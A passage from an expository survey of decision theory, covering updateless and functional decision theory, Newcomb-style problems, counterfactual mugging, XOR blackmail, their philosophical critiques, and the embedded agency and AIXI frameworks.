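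Game theorists also use mechanised graphs, and they too have to consider when an intervention happens. The main example in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) has a worker, who may be hard-working or lazy, decide whether to go to university. A firm that can see only her education then decides whether to hire her. Suppose a government sends every worker to university. If the firm doesn't know this when it chooses its hiring rule, it will treat a degree as it always has. If it does know, it can choose a different rule, because a degree no longer distinguishes hard workers from lazy ones. Earlier work on causal games assumed that either all the agents know of an intervention when they choose their policies or none of them do. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* allows some agents to know and others not to. It also uses the graphs to represent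 commitment, where an agent gains an advantage by fixing its policy before the game begins.

### Transparent boxes

Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if she saw it full. The graph now has an arrow from the prediction to the choice, because she sees the result of the prediction before she chooses.

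A rule now has to cover two observations, so there are four possible rules. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, their expected payoffs in dollars are:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 |
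| Take both | Take one | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,010 |

An agent who follows CDT and sees the million compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. An agent who follows EDT does the same, as in Skyrms's case where the predictor offers to show her the contents. Both agents therefore rarely see the million, and they get $11,000 on average. Before the prediction, either would choose to bind herself to take just one box if she sees the million in it, which would raise her average to $990,010.

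To get this result without a binding commitment, the agent has to choose a rule instead of an act, without conditioning on what she sees. Neither change is enough alone. If she chooses a rule but first updates on seeing the million, taking one box when it is full pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,001,000, so she takes both. If she ignores what she sees but still intervenes on the act, her credence in the million is the same for either act, and taking both is again better by $1,000.

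MacDermott and colleagues call a decision theory updateless if it makes both changes and updateful if it makes neither. They combine this distinction with the one between conditioning and intervening:

| | Evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful | Expected utility given the choice and the observation (EDT) | Expected utility given do(choice) and the observation (CDT) |
| Updateless | Expected utility given the rule | Expected utility given do(rule) |

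Both updateless theories recommend one box in Newcomb's original problem and one box on seeing the million in the transparent version. They still differ in other cases, since the updateless causal theory recommends defecting against an identical twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma. (The full classification has a third column, for functional decision theory.)

### What an updateless agent does with evidence

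The name "updateless" is a little misleading, because an updateless agent can respond to evidence. Her rule may prescribe different acts for different observations, but she doesn't use the observation to decide which rule is best.

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed the original updateless decision theory and gave an example where it matches updating. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the actual colour. The best rule across all possible orders of draws is to state the proportion of red balls among those left. After one red ball, the agent should say 4/9, just as it would if it had updated.

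Dai's first version did not update on the observation but still chose one act at a time, and he later noticed a flaw in it. The LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the flaw with a coin toss. The agent sees how the coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If it expects that it would have chosen $10 in the other case, its best choice is also $10. It can therefore end up choosing $10 in both cases, although it would get more by choosing $20 in both.

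Dai's corrected version compares complete rules. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a rule f as

EU(f) = sum over possible histories E of M(f, E) × U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability that the agent's reasoning assigns to history E if it implements f. The agent finds the best rule once, before it receives any input, and then applies that rule to whatever input arrives. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein point out that such an agent can always act as if it had conditioned on its observations, whereas an agent that conditions cannot always act as if it had chosen a policy. Judged by the beliefs the agent starts with, choosing a policy can therefore never be worse.

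### Why predictions should depend on rules

In some versions of the transparent problem, the predictor considers only how many boxes the agent will take, and it puts the million in the box if and only if it predicts she will take one. This rule can make the problem impossible. Suppose the agent takes one box if and only if the million is missing. If the predictor predicts that she will take one box, it puts the million in and she takes both. If it predicts that she will take both, it leaves the million out and she takes one. Every prediction about her is wrong, so no predictor could be 99% accurate.

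The graph of this version has a cycle, with one arrow from the choice to the prediction and another from the prediction to the choice. The difficulty also arises without a causal model, because the statistic "99% of those who take one box find it full" cannot be true of a population of such contrary people.

Christopher Meacham avoided the problem by forbidding contrary rules. MacDermott and colleagues instead make accurate predictions depend on the agent's rule, for instance on what she would do if she saw the million. The contrary agent would take both boxes in that case, so the predictor usually leaves the second box empty. She then takes only that box and gets nothing. Her rule is the worst of the four, but there is no contradiction. More generally, predictions can depend on rules, and choices on predictions, in any way without creating a cycle.

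*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) considers an agent who hears a prediction about herself. If any of several predictions would come true once she heard it, the predictor can steer her by choosing which one to announce. But which predictions would come true depends on how she would respond to each announcement, and she can choose a policy for responding that works to her advantage.

### A card game and a coin toss

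What an agent would have done on a different observation can matter even when nobody announces a prediction. In a game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If Bob's credence that the card is high is r, his expected loss is

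(1 − r)p² + r(1 − p)²

which is smallest at p = r, so he does best to state his real credence. He is in another room and can't read Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

They play once, and Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob will say 0 and she will lose nothing. If she keeps it hidden, and Bob knows that she would have hidden a high card too, he will say 0.5 and she will lose 25 cents. Showing the card looks like the obvious choice. But if Alice is someone who shows low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high, and with a high card she would have lost a dollar. The average losses are

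show low cards: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

hide every card: 0.5 × $0.25 + 0.5 × $0.25 = $0.25

Before the draw, Alice would want to commit visibly to hiding every card. An updateless Alice hides the low card without having made any commitment.

Demski and Garrabrant say that the game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. On heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay it $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks you for the $100. You will never meet it again.

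If you pay, you lose $100 and gain nothing. But to someone who doesn't yet know how the coin landed, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Dai's theory recommends paying if Omega is accurate enough. If Omega predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability p, paying is better when 5,000(2p − 1) > 50, so p only has to be above 0.505.

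### Is it rational to take the worse option?

An agent who hands over the $100 knows how the coin landed, and an agent who takes one box in the transparent Newcomb problem can see the extra $1,000 she is leaving behind. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that the rational choice in the transparent problem is to take both boxes, which guarantees $1,000 more, although nearly everyone who takes one box ends up with a million. This objection is stronger than the usual case against taking one box in the original problem, where the agent is unsure what the box contains, because an agent who can see the million cannot treat her choice as evidence that it is there.

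Defenders of updateless theories reply that she would have committed in advance to the act that now looks worse. If that commitment would have been worth making, they say, she can get the same benefit by being someone who acts as if she had made it. Nesov stresses that the person facing Omega learned of the arrangement only after the toss, so she never had the chance to sign a contract. Only her way of making decisions could have earned her the $10,000.

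A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still deny that paying is rational now, just as she can accept that it is advantageous to be someone who takes one box and still take both. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post, suggests treating such acts as "cooperating with your past self", a consideration separate from decision theory, and reaches the same recommendations. Some people may find this easier to accept, but it doesn't explain why a present self who gains nothing by cooperating should do so.

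The reply "do what you would have committed to" also gives a causal decision theorist no definite advice until someone specifies when she would have made the commitment. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a simulation. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent who follows CDT would commit to paying if asked before the scan. If asked after the scan but before learning the result of the toss, she would refuse, because she could no longer affect the simulation. An agent who follows EDT would normally agree at either time.

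The best policy also depends on what the past self expected. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. If a fraction n of encounters are with No-mega and the rest with Omega, paying is worth an average of $4,950(1 − n) per encounter and refusing is worth $10,000n. Paying is better only if n is below about 0.33. An updateless agent who is certain that she has met Omega still has to use her estimate of n from before the meeting. Another commenter thought this was obviously wrong. Demski and Garrabrant raise the more general problem that an earlier self can choose the best policy only if it can foresee every situation that might arise, whereas realistic agents sometimes think of new possibilities.

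Updateless reasoning also supports carrying out threats at a loss. Standard game theory treats hunting down a thief over a small sum as irrational, because the money is already gone and revenge would cost more than the thief took. But if people rarely steal from someone who always takes revenge, a policy of revenge can prevent more losses than it causes. Some people will see this as an advantage of the theory, and others as a reason for worry.

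Cooper and colleagues study a way for causal decision theorists to get the benefits of the best advance policy while evaluating acts by their effects. If the predictor simulates the agent, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real box. Let s be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose she cares about what the real agent receives. Taking one box then gains 1,000,000s and costs 1,000(1 − s), so CDT recommends it whenever s is above 1/1001. At s = 0.5, taking one box is better by $499,500.

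Cooper and colleagues prove that this approach extends to many cases without literal simulations, provided that the other parts of the world depend smoothly on the agent's policy. The policy that is best to choose in advance is then always among those that CDT permits, though CDT may permit others too. The approach can fail when the dependence is discontinuous, as when a small change in the agent's probabilities makes the predictor switch its prediction. It also requires the agent to take seriously the idea that she may be part of the predictor's reasoning, which is easier to believe if the predictor runs a detailed simulation of her than if it guesses from her facial expression.

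### Scoring whole decision theories

Authors who claim that one decision theory outperforms another often fail to specify how they measure performance. Sjölander's preprint of June 2026 offers a measure. It adds two variables to a structural causal model: D, the decision theory a person follows, and M, her beliefs about the model. Together they determine her act. The score of a theory d is the average utility in the population if an intervention made everyone follow d:

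score(d) = E[U | do(D = d)]

Sjölander has in mind a policy-maker who asks which way of deciding to promote through education or regulation.

In his definitions, EDT and CDT both use population averages. EDT picks the act whose performers do best on average, and CDT picks the act that would have the best average result if everyone performed it. He adds a third theory, personal decision theory (PDT), under which each person maximises the utility she expects for herself from each act. His results rest on two assumptions:

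- Followers of each theory have correct beliefs about the quantities that the theory uses.
- A person's decision theory affects her utility only through her act.

He proves three theorems. The first is that if beliefs are correct, all followers of EDT perform the same act as each other, and so do all followers of CDT. The other two use both assumptions. They show that CDT scores at least as high as any theory that prescribes the same act to everyone, including EDT, and that PDT scores at least as high as any other theory.

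To see how PDT can do better than CDT, suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and the other 40% not smoking. Each person gets utility 1 from the option that suits her and 0 from the other. Average utility is 0.6 under CDT, because everyone smokes, and 1 under PDT, because each person does what suits her.

PDT's advantage comes from its followers' knowledge. In a structural causal model, a person's random terms and her act together determine her utility exactly. So if she has correct beliefs about her own case, in Sjölander's sense, she is certain how each act would turn out for her. Unsurprisingly, people who know this and choose accordingly do at least as well as anyone else. The theorem doesn't cover a person who is unsure how smoking would affect her, and decision theory is mainly for situations like hers.

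This comparison also relies on a weaker version of CDT than the one philosophers defend. Lewis's formula uses the agent's own credences about how outcomes depend on her acts, so a woman who knows she dislikes smoking will take that into account. Given the same information about herself, she would make the same decision under PDT. Sjölander suspects that some authors already take CDT to be about the individual's own utility. If so, PDT looks more like CDT for people with complete information than like a rival theory.

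His treatment of Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on PDT. There, the person's decision theory may affect the prediction, and through it her payoff, whatever she does. This breaks the second assumption, so the theorems that favour CDT and PDT no longer apply. With correct beliefs, followers of CDT and PDT take both boxes, and followers of EDT take one if the predictor is accurate enough. The scores, in dollars, are

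CDT: 1,000 + 1,000,000 × P(no prediction of "both" | do(D = CDT))

EDT: 1,000,000 × P(no prediction of "both" | do(D = EDT))

Suppose making people follow CDT instead of EDT raises by Δ the probability that the predictor foresees "both". CDT then scores higher only if Δ is below 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

EDT's threshold for recommending one box has the same value, but it applies to the correlation between choices and predictions, whereas Δ is a causal effect. A predictor who goes by age, sex and education could be right about most people and still have a Δ of zero, because teaching someone a new decision theory changes none of these. CDT would then score $1,000 more than EDT. If the predictor observes eye movements or brain activity, which a person's decision theory may affect, Δ could be close to 1, in which case EDT would score far more than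 CDT. The agent can't tell from an accurate track record alone which kind of predictor it faces.

A theory that randomises may do better than both. Suppose the predictor knows how likely a person is to take both boxes and predicts whichever choice is more likely. Someone who takes both boxes 49% of the time would always find the million and would average $1,000,490.

These scores are unlikely to persuade a committed two-boxer, who may already accept that being a one-boxer earns more money. Sjölander's intervention on D is close to MacDermott and colleagues' intervention on the rule, so using his score already means judging people by their policies. EDT doesn't always score higher than CDT, either. If the boxes are transparent and the 99% predictor responds to what people have learned, both theories score $11,000, while an updateless theory scores $990,010.

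## Treating the output of an algorithm as a cause

An agent who chooses whole rules takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, but she may still defect against an exact copy of herself. Suppose someone runs the same program on two computers and offers each run a choice between cooperating and defecting. The runs can't communicate, and each cares only about its own payoff. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses these payoffs, with the first run's listed first:

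| | Second run cooperates | Second run defects |
|---|---|---|
| First run cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First run defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The program is deterministic and both runs have the same input, so they will make the same choice. CDT still recommends defecting. If p is the first run's credence that the second will cooperate, the expected utility of cooperating is 2p and that of defecting is 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, which is higher for any p. Two runs of a program that follows CDT therefore get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if the program cooperated.

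### Two graphs of the twin dilemma

MacDermott and colleagues show that one can draw this dilemma in two ways, depending on what it means to intervene on a policy. One graph has the shared source code as a common cause:

action 1 ← policy 1 ← source code → policy 2 → action 2

Intervening on policy 1 means physically changing what the first computer produced when it compiled the code. This cuts the arrow from the source code to policy 1 but does not affect the second computer. The second run's probability of cooperating is still p, so the expected utilities are 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, as before, and the first run defects. Choosing a policy helped in Newcomb's problem because the predictor had examined the agent's rule, so an arrow ran from the rule to the prediction, whereas no arrow runs from one twin's policy to the other's.

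The other graph has the program's output above both actions:

action 1 ← program's output → action 2

Intervening on the output means supposing that the program gives a different answer in every run, so both actions change together. The first run gets 2 if the output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect", so it cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical-causal model, because the variable at the top is a mathematical fact about the program instead of an event in either computer.

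An engineer could also get cooperation in the source-code graph by rewriting the code before anyone copies it. An agent that follows CDT and expects to be copied will rewrite itself to cooperate, since this raises its payoff from 1 to 2. Once the copy exists, CDT recommends defecting, because rewriting one copy doesn't change the other. In the output graph, it makes no difference when the code is copied.

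### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) build a general theory on graphs of the second kind. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, counting that output's effects wherever anyone runs or predicts the procedure.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two working calculators on opposite sides of the world that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but it would be odd to imagine that the sum had a different answer and only one calculator showed it. If both calculators also happen to be pink, it is easy to imagine that one was green and the other still pink. They say that the displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function, whereas the colours are merely correlated.

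The theory's formula is

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph, x is what she has observed and V is utility. The expression inside do() is a variable in her graph that stands for the output of the calculation she is carrying out. This is less circular than it looks, because she doesn't need to know the output's value in advance, and a standard theorem in the theory of computation shows how to write programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

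The formula differs from CDT's in two ways. It intervenes on the output of the procedure instead of the physical act, and it doesn't condition on x. The observation only determines which variable she intervenes on, so FDT is updateless. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, but they think this matters only in some problems with several agents.)

FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem, a combination that neither EDT nor CDT gives. The predictor has a model of the agent's decision procedure, so the procedure's output affects the prediction. The lesion doesn't calculate what the agent will do, so no arrow runs from that output to cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even followers of CDT distinguish the two cases in advance, since they would gladly bind themselves to take one box but would see no benefit in doing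 the same to avoid smoking.

### Cheating Death

People disagree about Newcomb's problem, so Soares and Levinstein, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017; journal version Levinstein and Soares 2020), look for cases in which CDT's advice is harder to defend. In one, Death perfectly predicts whether the agent will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, survival is worth $1,000, and fleeing costs $1. A follower of CDT who deliberates until her credences settle will have a credence of 0.5005 that she will stay. If she then acts with those probabilities, she will flee almost half the time and pay a dollar to die in Aleppo instead. Under FDT, she supposes that Death's prediction would change with her decision. Staying is then worth $0 and fleeing −$1, so she stays, and her reasoning is stable.

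In Arif Ahmed's variant, fleeing is free, and someone offers her a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin, but not how it will land. She has an even chance of surviving if she buys it and lets it decide where she goes, and is certain to die otherwise. FDT values the coin at 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499 and either city at 0, so it recommends buying. CDT also values the coin at 499, but it treats Death's location as independent of her choice. At least one city therefore seems to offer at least an even chance of survival for free, which is worth 500 or more, so under CDT she turns down the coin.

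Soares and Levinstein then add a third destination, Mount Olympus. Climbing it costs $1,001, which is more than survival is worth, but anyone who dies there gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Olympus is the worst choice in every column, so every standard version of CDT rules it out, and CDT's followers die with a payoff of 0. A follower of FDT considers only the cases in which Death is where she is, so she climbs Olympus and gets 500.

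A committed two-boxer won't find Olympus any more persuasive than Newcomb's problem, since the act associated with good outcomes is again worse in every state. The coin is harder for her to dismiss because neither city dominates it. Buying it is better than staying if Death is in Damascus and better than fleeing if Death is in Aleppo. Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it.

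### XOR blackmail

EDT also recommends the coin and the mountain, so these cases don't separate it from FDT. A case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* does. A program that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the program perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. She then sends a message asking for $100 million if exactly one of these is true:

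- There is no scandal, and the program will pay on receiving the message.
- There is a scandal, and the program will not pay on receiving the message.

The message explains all this but doesn't say which of the two is true. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with termites instead of the scandal and call it XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or", which in logic means "exactly one of the two".

Suppose the message arrives. Given that the program pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. Given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying.

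Under CDT, paying can't prevent a scandal. If s is the program's credence in the scandal after reading the message, its expected loss in millions is 150s + 100 if it pays and 150s if it doesn't, so it refuses.

FDT also recommends refusing. The program's output affects whether the message arrives, but not whether there is a scandal:

scandal → message ← program's output → payment

The expected losses, in millions of dollars, are

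pay: 0.004 × 150 + 0.996 × 100 = 100.2

refuse: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

A program that pays therefore loses $100 million in almost every case where there was no scandal. The scandal and the output are independent causes of the message, but they become correlated once the message arrives, as smoking and the genetic condition did after the oracle's news. EDT counts this correlation as a reason to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defence doesn't help, because an agent with perfect knowledge of her own desires would still pay.

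CDT and FDT recommend the same action but differ on what would have happened if the program had chosen differently. Suppose there is a scandal and the program has refused to pay. According to CDT, if it had paid, the message would still have come, so the perfect predictor would have been wrong. According to FDT, the message would never have come.

An evidentialist can also refuse if she evaluates rules before any message arrives, because the expected losses given each rule are again 100.2 and 0.6. The case is therefore an objection only to evidential theories that update on the message.

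### Why one node for the action is not enough

At a more basic level, Soares and Fallenstein object to representing the agent's action as a single node in a causal graph. An accurate description of a computer contains a large number of transistors that together produce the action, but no single object that is the action. A modeller can group the transistors into one node, but if a program spreads itself across several machines, it is unclear which parts to include. Grouping them also discards information that may affect the choice. If some actions take more computation than others, choosing one of them could overheat the processor, and a model without the transistors may leave this out. Soares and Fallenstein think some graph could probably represent such a case, but they don't know how to construct it.

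They also doubt that an agent with a faulty decision theory would repair it. A CDT agent would rewrite itself to deal with future predictions, but not with predictions based on a copy of its code that someone has already taken. Suppose a researcher has stolen an agent's original code and has a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent paid her $100 million. She will release the virus only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Before she decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it never pays. A CDT agent declines, because rewriting itself now has no effect on the stolen code, and if she releases the virus, paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. Depending on how its causal graph is drawn, it might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Under a logical graph, the researcher's copy would make the same decision about rewriting as the agent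 does, so the agent rewrites itself and she never releases the virus.

A node for the program's output is even harder to construct than a node for the action. The modeller has to group the transistors together and also recognise the same program in other physical systems, where it may be disguised or in a different programming language. Soares and Fallenstein say that no satisfactory method exists.

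### Supposing that the output were different

A program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the twins' program defects, then "the program returns *cooperate*" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 3159". FDT therefore relies on logical counterfactuals, claims about what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. Yudkowsky and Soares would like a general operation that takes any mathematical statement and gives the probabilities that would hold if it were true, but they don't know how to define one. Their formula instead takes the graph G as given. They say working out such graphs from observation and experiment may be the largest open problem for the theory.

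Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, and *On Functional Decision Theory* is based on his report. He argues that the gap is serious. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, supposing that the procedure returned "both boxes" would imply that the opaque box was empty and also that it contained a million dollars and a round square. An agent might avoid this by not drawing some of these consequences, but then her revised credences would break the laws of probability, because she would be certain of elementary arithmetic and of something that arithmetic rules out. Schwarz thinks this undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem by Joyce, which derives expected utility from conditions on preference and belief, also applies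 to FDT.

Schwarz also asks whether the procedure would still give the same answers to all other problems if it gave a different answer to one. If it would not, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They argue that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. They add that an agent doesn't need a complete theory, only answers to narrow questions such as how a prediction would change if her output did. This is a fair reply for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what her procedure will return, but it helps less once she has, because she must then suppose an output she has already ruled out.

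Schwarz suggests that the agent instead suppose something possible, that she is the kind of agent who chooses a particular act. This works for a predictor who has examined her, because the predictor would have seen something different if she had been a different kind of agent. It is less clear that this works for the twins, because even if one run had been a different kind of agent, the other could still have been the same, as in the source-code graph. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reject it because she would still have to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function would get a different result.

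There is also no experiment that would measure the effect of a different output. An experimenter can assign acts or rules to people at random, but she can't make a program return something other than what it returns. If she edits the code, she has a different program. If she tampers with one computer, it miscalculates, and the program's correct output is the same as before. She could edit the twins' shared code before anyone copies it so that both runs cooperate, but this is an ordinary intervention on a common cause. She would learn nothing from it about two programs that different people wrote independently, which FDT is also meant to cover. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, imagine two species that develop the same decision theory without any contact.

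### How similar is similar enough?

Exact copies are the easy case. Soares and Fallenstein also describe an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the twins' payoffs, the expected utilities under FDT are

cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

so the agent should cooperate. If the opponent matched her less than 75% of the time, she should defect. Here the description of the opponent supplies the figure of 80%. For two programs that merely resemble each other, or two people, someone would have to say how much of the correlation between them is logical. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms and doesn't have one.

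Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to voting. Ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each will get $1,000,000 if all ten do. Yudkowsky and Soares think people who all follow FDT would vote, because each would recognise that the others were reasoning the same way. That may be right for ten people who know they share a decision theory and have the same information. In an ordinary electorate, people vote or stay at home for many different reasons, and FDT gives no rule for deciding whose choices depend on whose.

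The theory's advice can change with the choice of graph. In the case of the psychopath button, Soares and Levinstein treat psychopathy as a matter of what one would do in various circumstances. The agent's output then affects whether he is a psychopath, so he shouldn't press the button. But they allow that one could also treat psychopathy as a condition that his output doesn't affect. In that case, with the earlier figures, he should press if his initial credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05.

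They choose the second kind of graph for Joyce's assassin, whose lesion makes her more likely to shoot and certain to miss. They argue that FDT's inputs determine its output, so a lesion can't change that output and must affect her behaviour by some other route. In their version, 20% of people have the lesion, hitting the king is worth 10 and missing is worth −30. When her decision procedure controls what she does, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, so FDT recommends it.

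But 80% of those with the lesion shoot, compared with 10% of those without, so two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion. Those who shoot average about −16.7, while those who refrain get 0. Soares and Levinstein blame these poor results on factors outside FDT's control. A two-boxer gives much the same explanation of why she isn't rich. Defenders of FDT therefore can't rely only on how well people do on average. They also need to say which correlations are logical, but they have no general account of this.

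### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill observes that many people in the rationality community, which is associated with the forum LessWrong, take FDT very seriously, whereas academic decision theorists do not and have said little about it in public. Schwarz rejects FDT mainly because it can recommend an act that is plainly bad for the agent. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to release information that would ruin you, and a single payment of $1 would stop her. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" and thinks the lower chance of being threatened is irrelevant to someone who has already received a threat.

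Yudkowsky and Soares give an even starker example. A blackmailer writes a program that will publish information costing both her and her victim $1,000,000 unless the victim pays her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she wrongly predicts this of 0.09% of people who would refuse. A policy of paying costs the victim $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. FDT therefore recommends that even a victim who has received the threat and knows that the prediction was wrong should refuse, losing $1,000,000 to save $1,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, FDT would recommend paying.

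They accept that this is odd, but think that intuitions about such cases are unreliable. Suppose a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if she predicts that you will pay her $1,000 when you arrive. Once you are there, paying gains you nothing. The problem has the same structure as Newcomb's with transparent boxes, but some philosophers would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gratitude may explain the difference. They also answer the objection that nobody can control what a mathematical function returns. A deterministic agent can perform only one act, they reply, so CDT also requires her to imagine something impossible. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

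He also disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among people who have already received a threat, those who pay do better, though known refusers may do better among all the people whom a blackmailer might threaten. Yudkowsky and Soares mean the second comparison, and they limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They don't have a formal definition of fairness.

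Schwarz's example of a man deciding whether to have children tests this limit. The man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children. A man who had the same father but followed CDT would have no children and a much better life.

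A defender who calls this case unfair because the father's choice affects the outcome would have to say the same of the twin dilemma, where the other twin's choice affects the outcome. A better reply uses a point that Yudkowsky and Soares make about a different game, which punishes everyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent. They suggest comparing the FDT agent's results in that game with a CDT agent's results in a game built around a copy of him. On that approach, the man who follows CDT should have a father who also followed CDT, so the man would probably not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how to translate problems this way in general.

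Schwarz would build an agent that resists blackmail and cooperates with its copies by giving a CDT agent different desires. If each twin counts the other's payoff as much as its own, cooperating is worth 4 or 3, depending on what the other does, and defecting is worth 3 or 2, so CDT recommends cooperating. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer. This may be a good way to design an agent, but it doesn't answer the question about selfish twins.

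### Doing without logical variables

Soares and Fallenstein credit Spohn with independently discovering that an agent should evaluate changes in the output of her decision algorithm instead of her physical act. Spohn's theory recommends one-boxing and puts the agent's mental states into the causal model. Soares and Levinstein call it a very non-standard version of CDT and the one possible exception to their claim that CDT forbids climbing Olympus. An advantage of his approach is that an agent's intentions could have been different without any change in mathematics, but the model must then include a physical connection between her mental states and the prediction.

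Sjölander's method for scoring decision theories across a population also uses only ordinary structural equations. In a population of identical twins who play the game above, a theory that makes both twins cooperate would score 2, and CDT would score 1. An experimenter could check these scores by teaching different theories to different pairs. But the experiment would measure the effect of teaching both twins, while FDT is meant to guide a single twin, who can't teach the other anything.

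## Agents that are part of the environment they model

Functional decision theory needs a graph, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as given. A real agent would have to work out this graph from inside the world that the graph describes. Most theories of rational agents don't allow for this because they place the agent outside its environment.

Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

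Emmy, the example agent in "Embedded Agency", is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined inputs and outputs separating her from the rest of that world, and she is too small to hold an exact model of it. Her choice is also a fact about the world. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means to say that this action is better than the ones she doesn't take.

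Alexei is a dualistic agent, who is separate from his environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Emmy is an embedded agent, who is part of her environment, smaller than it and made of the same material.

### AIXI, a theory of Alexei

Researchers have a precise theory of agents like Alexei, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 under the name AIXI. At each step the agent sends out an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r, until a final step m. At step k, AIXI chooses

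a_k := arg max over a_k, sum over o_k r_k, … max over a_m, sum over o_m r_m, of [r_k + … + r_m] × W

W = sum of 2^(−length of q) over all programs q for which U(q, a_1 … a_m) = o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m

The formula is easiest to read from the end. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and each program q is a hypothesis about the environment. Given a series of actions, q returns a series of observations and rewards. W adds up the weights of all the programs that would return one particular series. Shorter programs have more weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 12-bit program has 1/4,096. The series includes everything AIXI has already observed, so AIXI learns by dropping any program that gets a past observation wrong.

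The square brackets contain the total reward from now until step m. The terms in front of them describe planning. Each "sum" averages over what AIXI might receive next, and each "max" represents the assumption that AIXI will then take the best action available. "Arg max" returns the action with the highest expected total reward.

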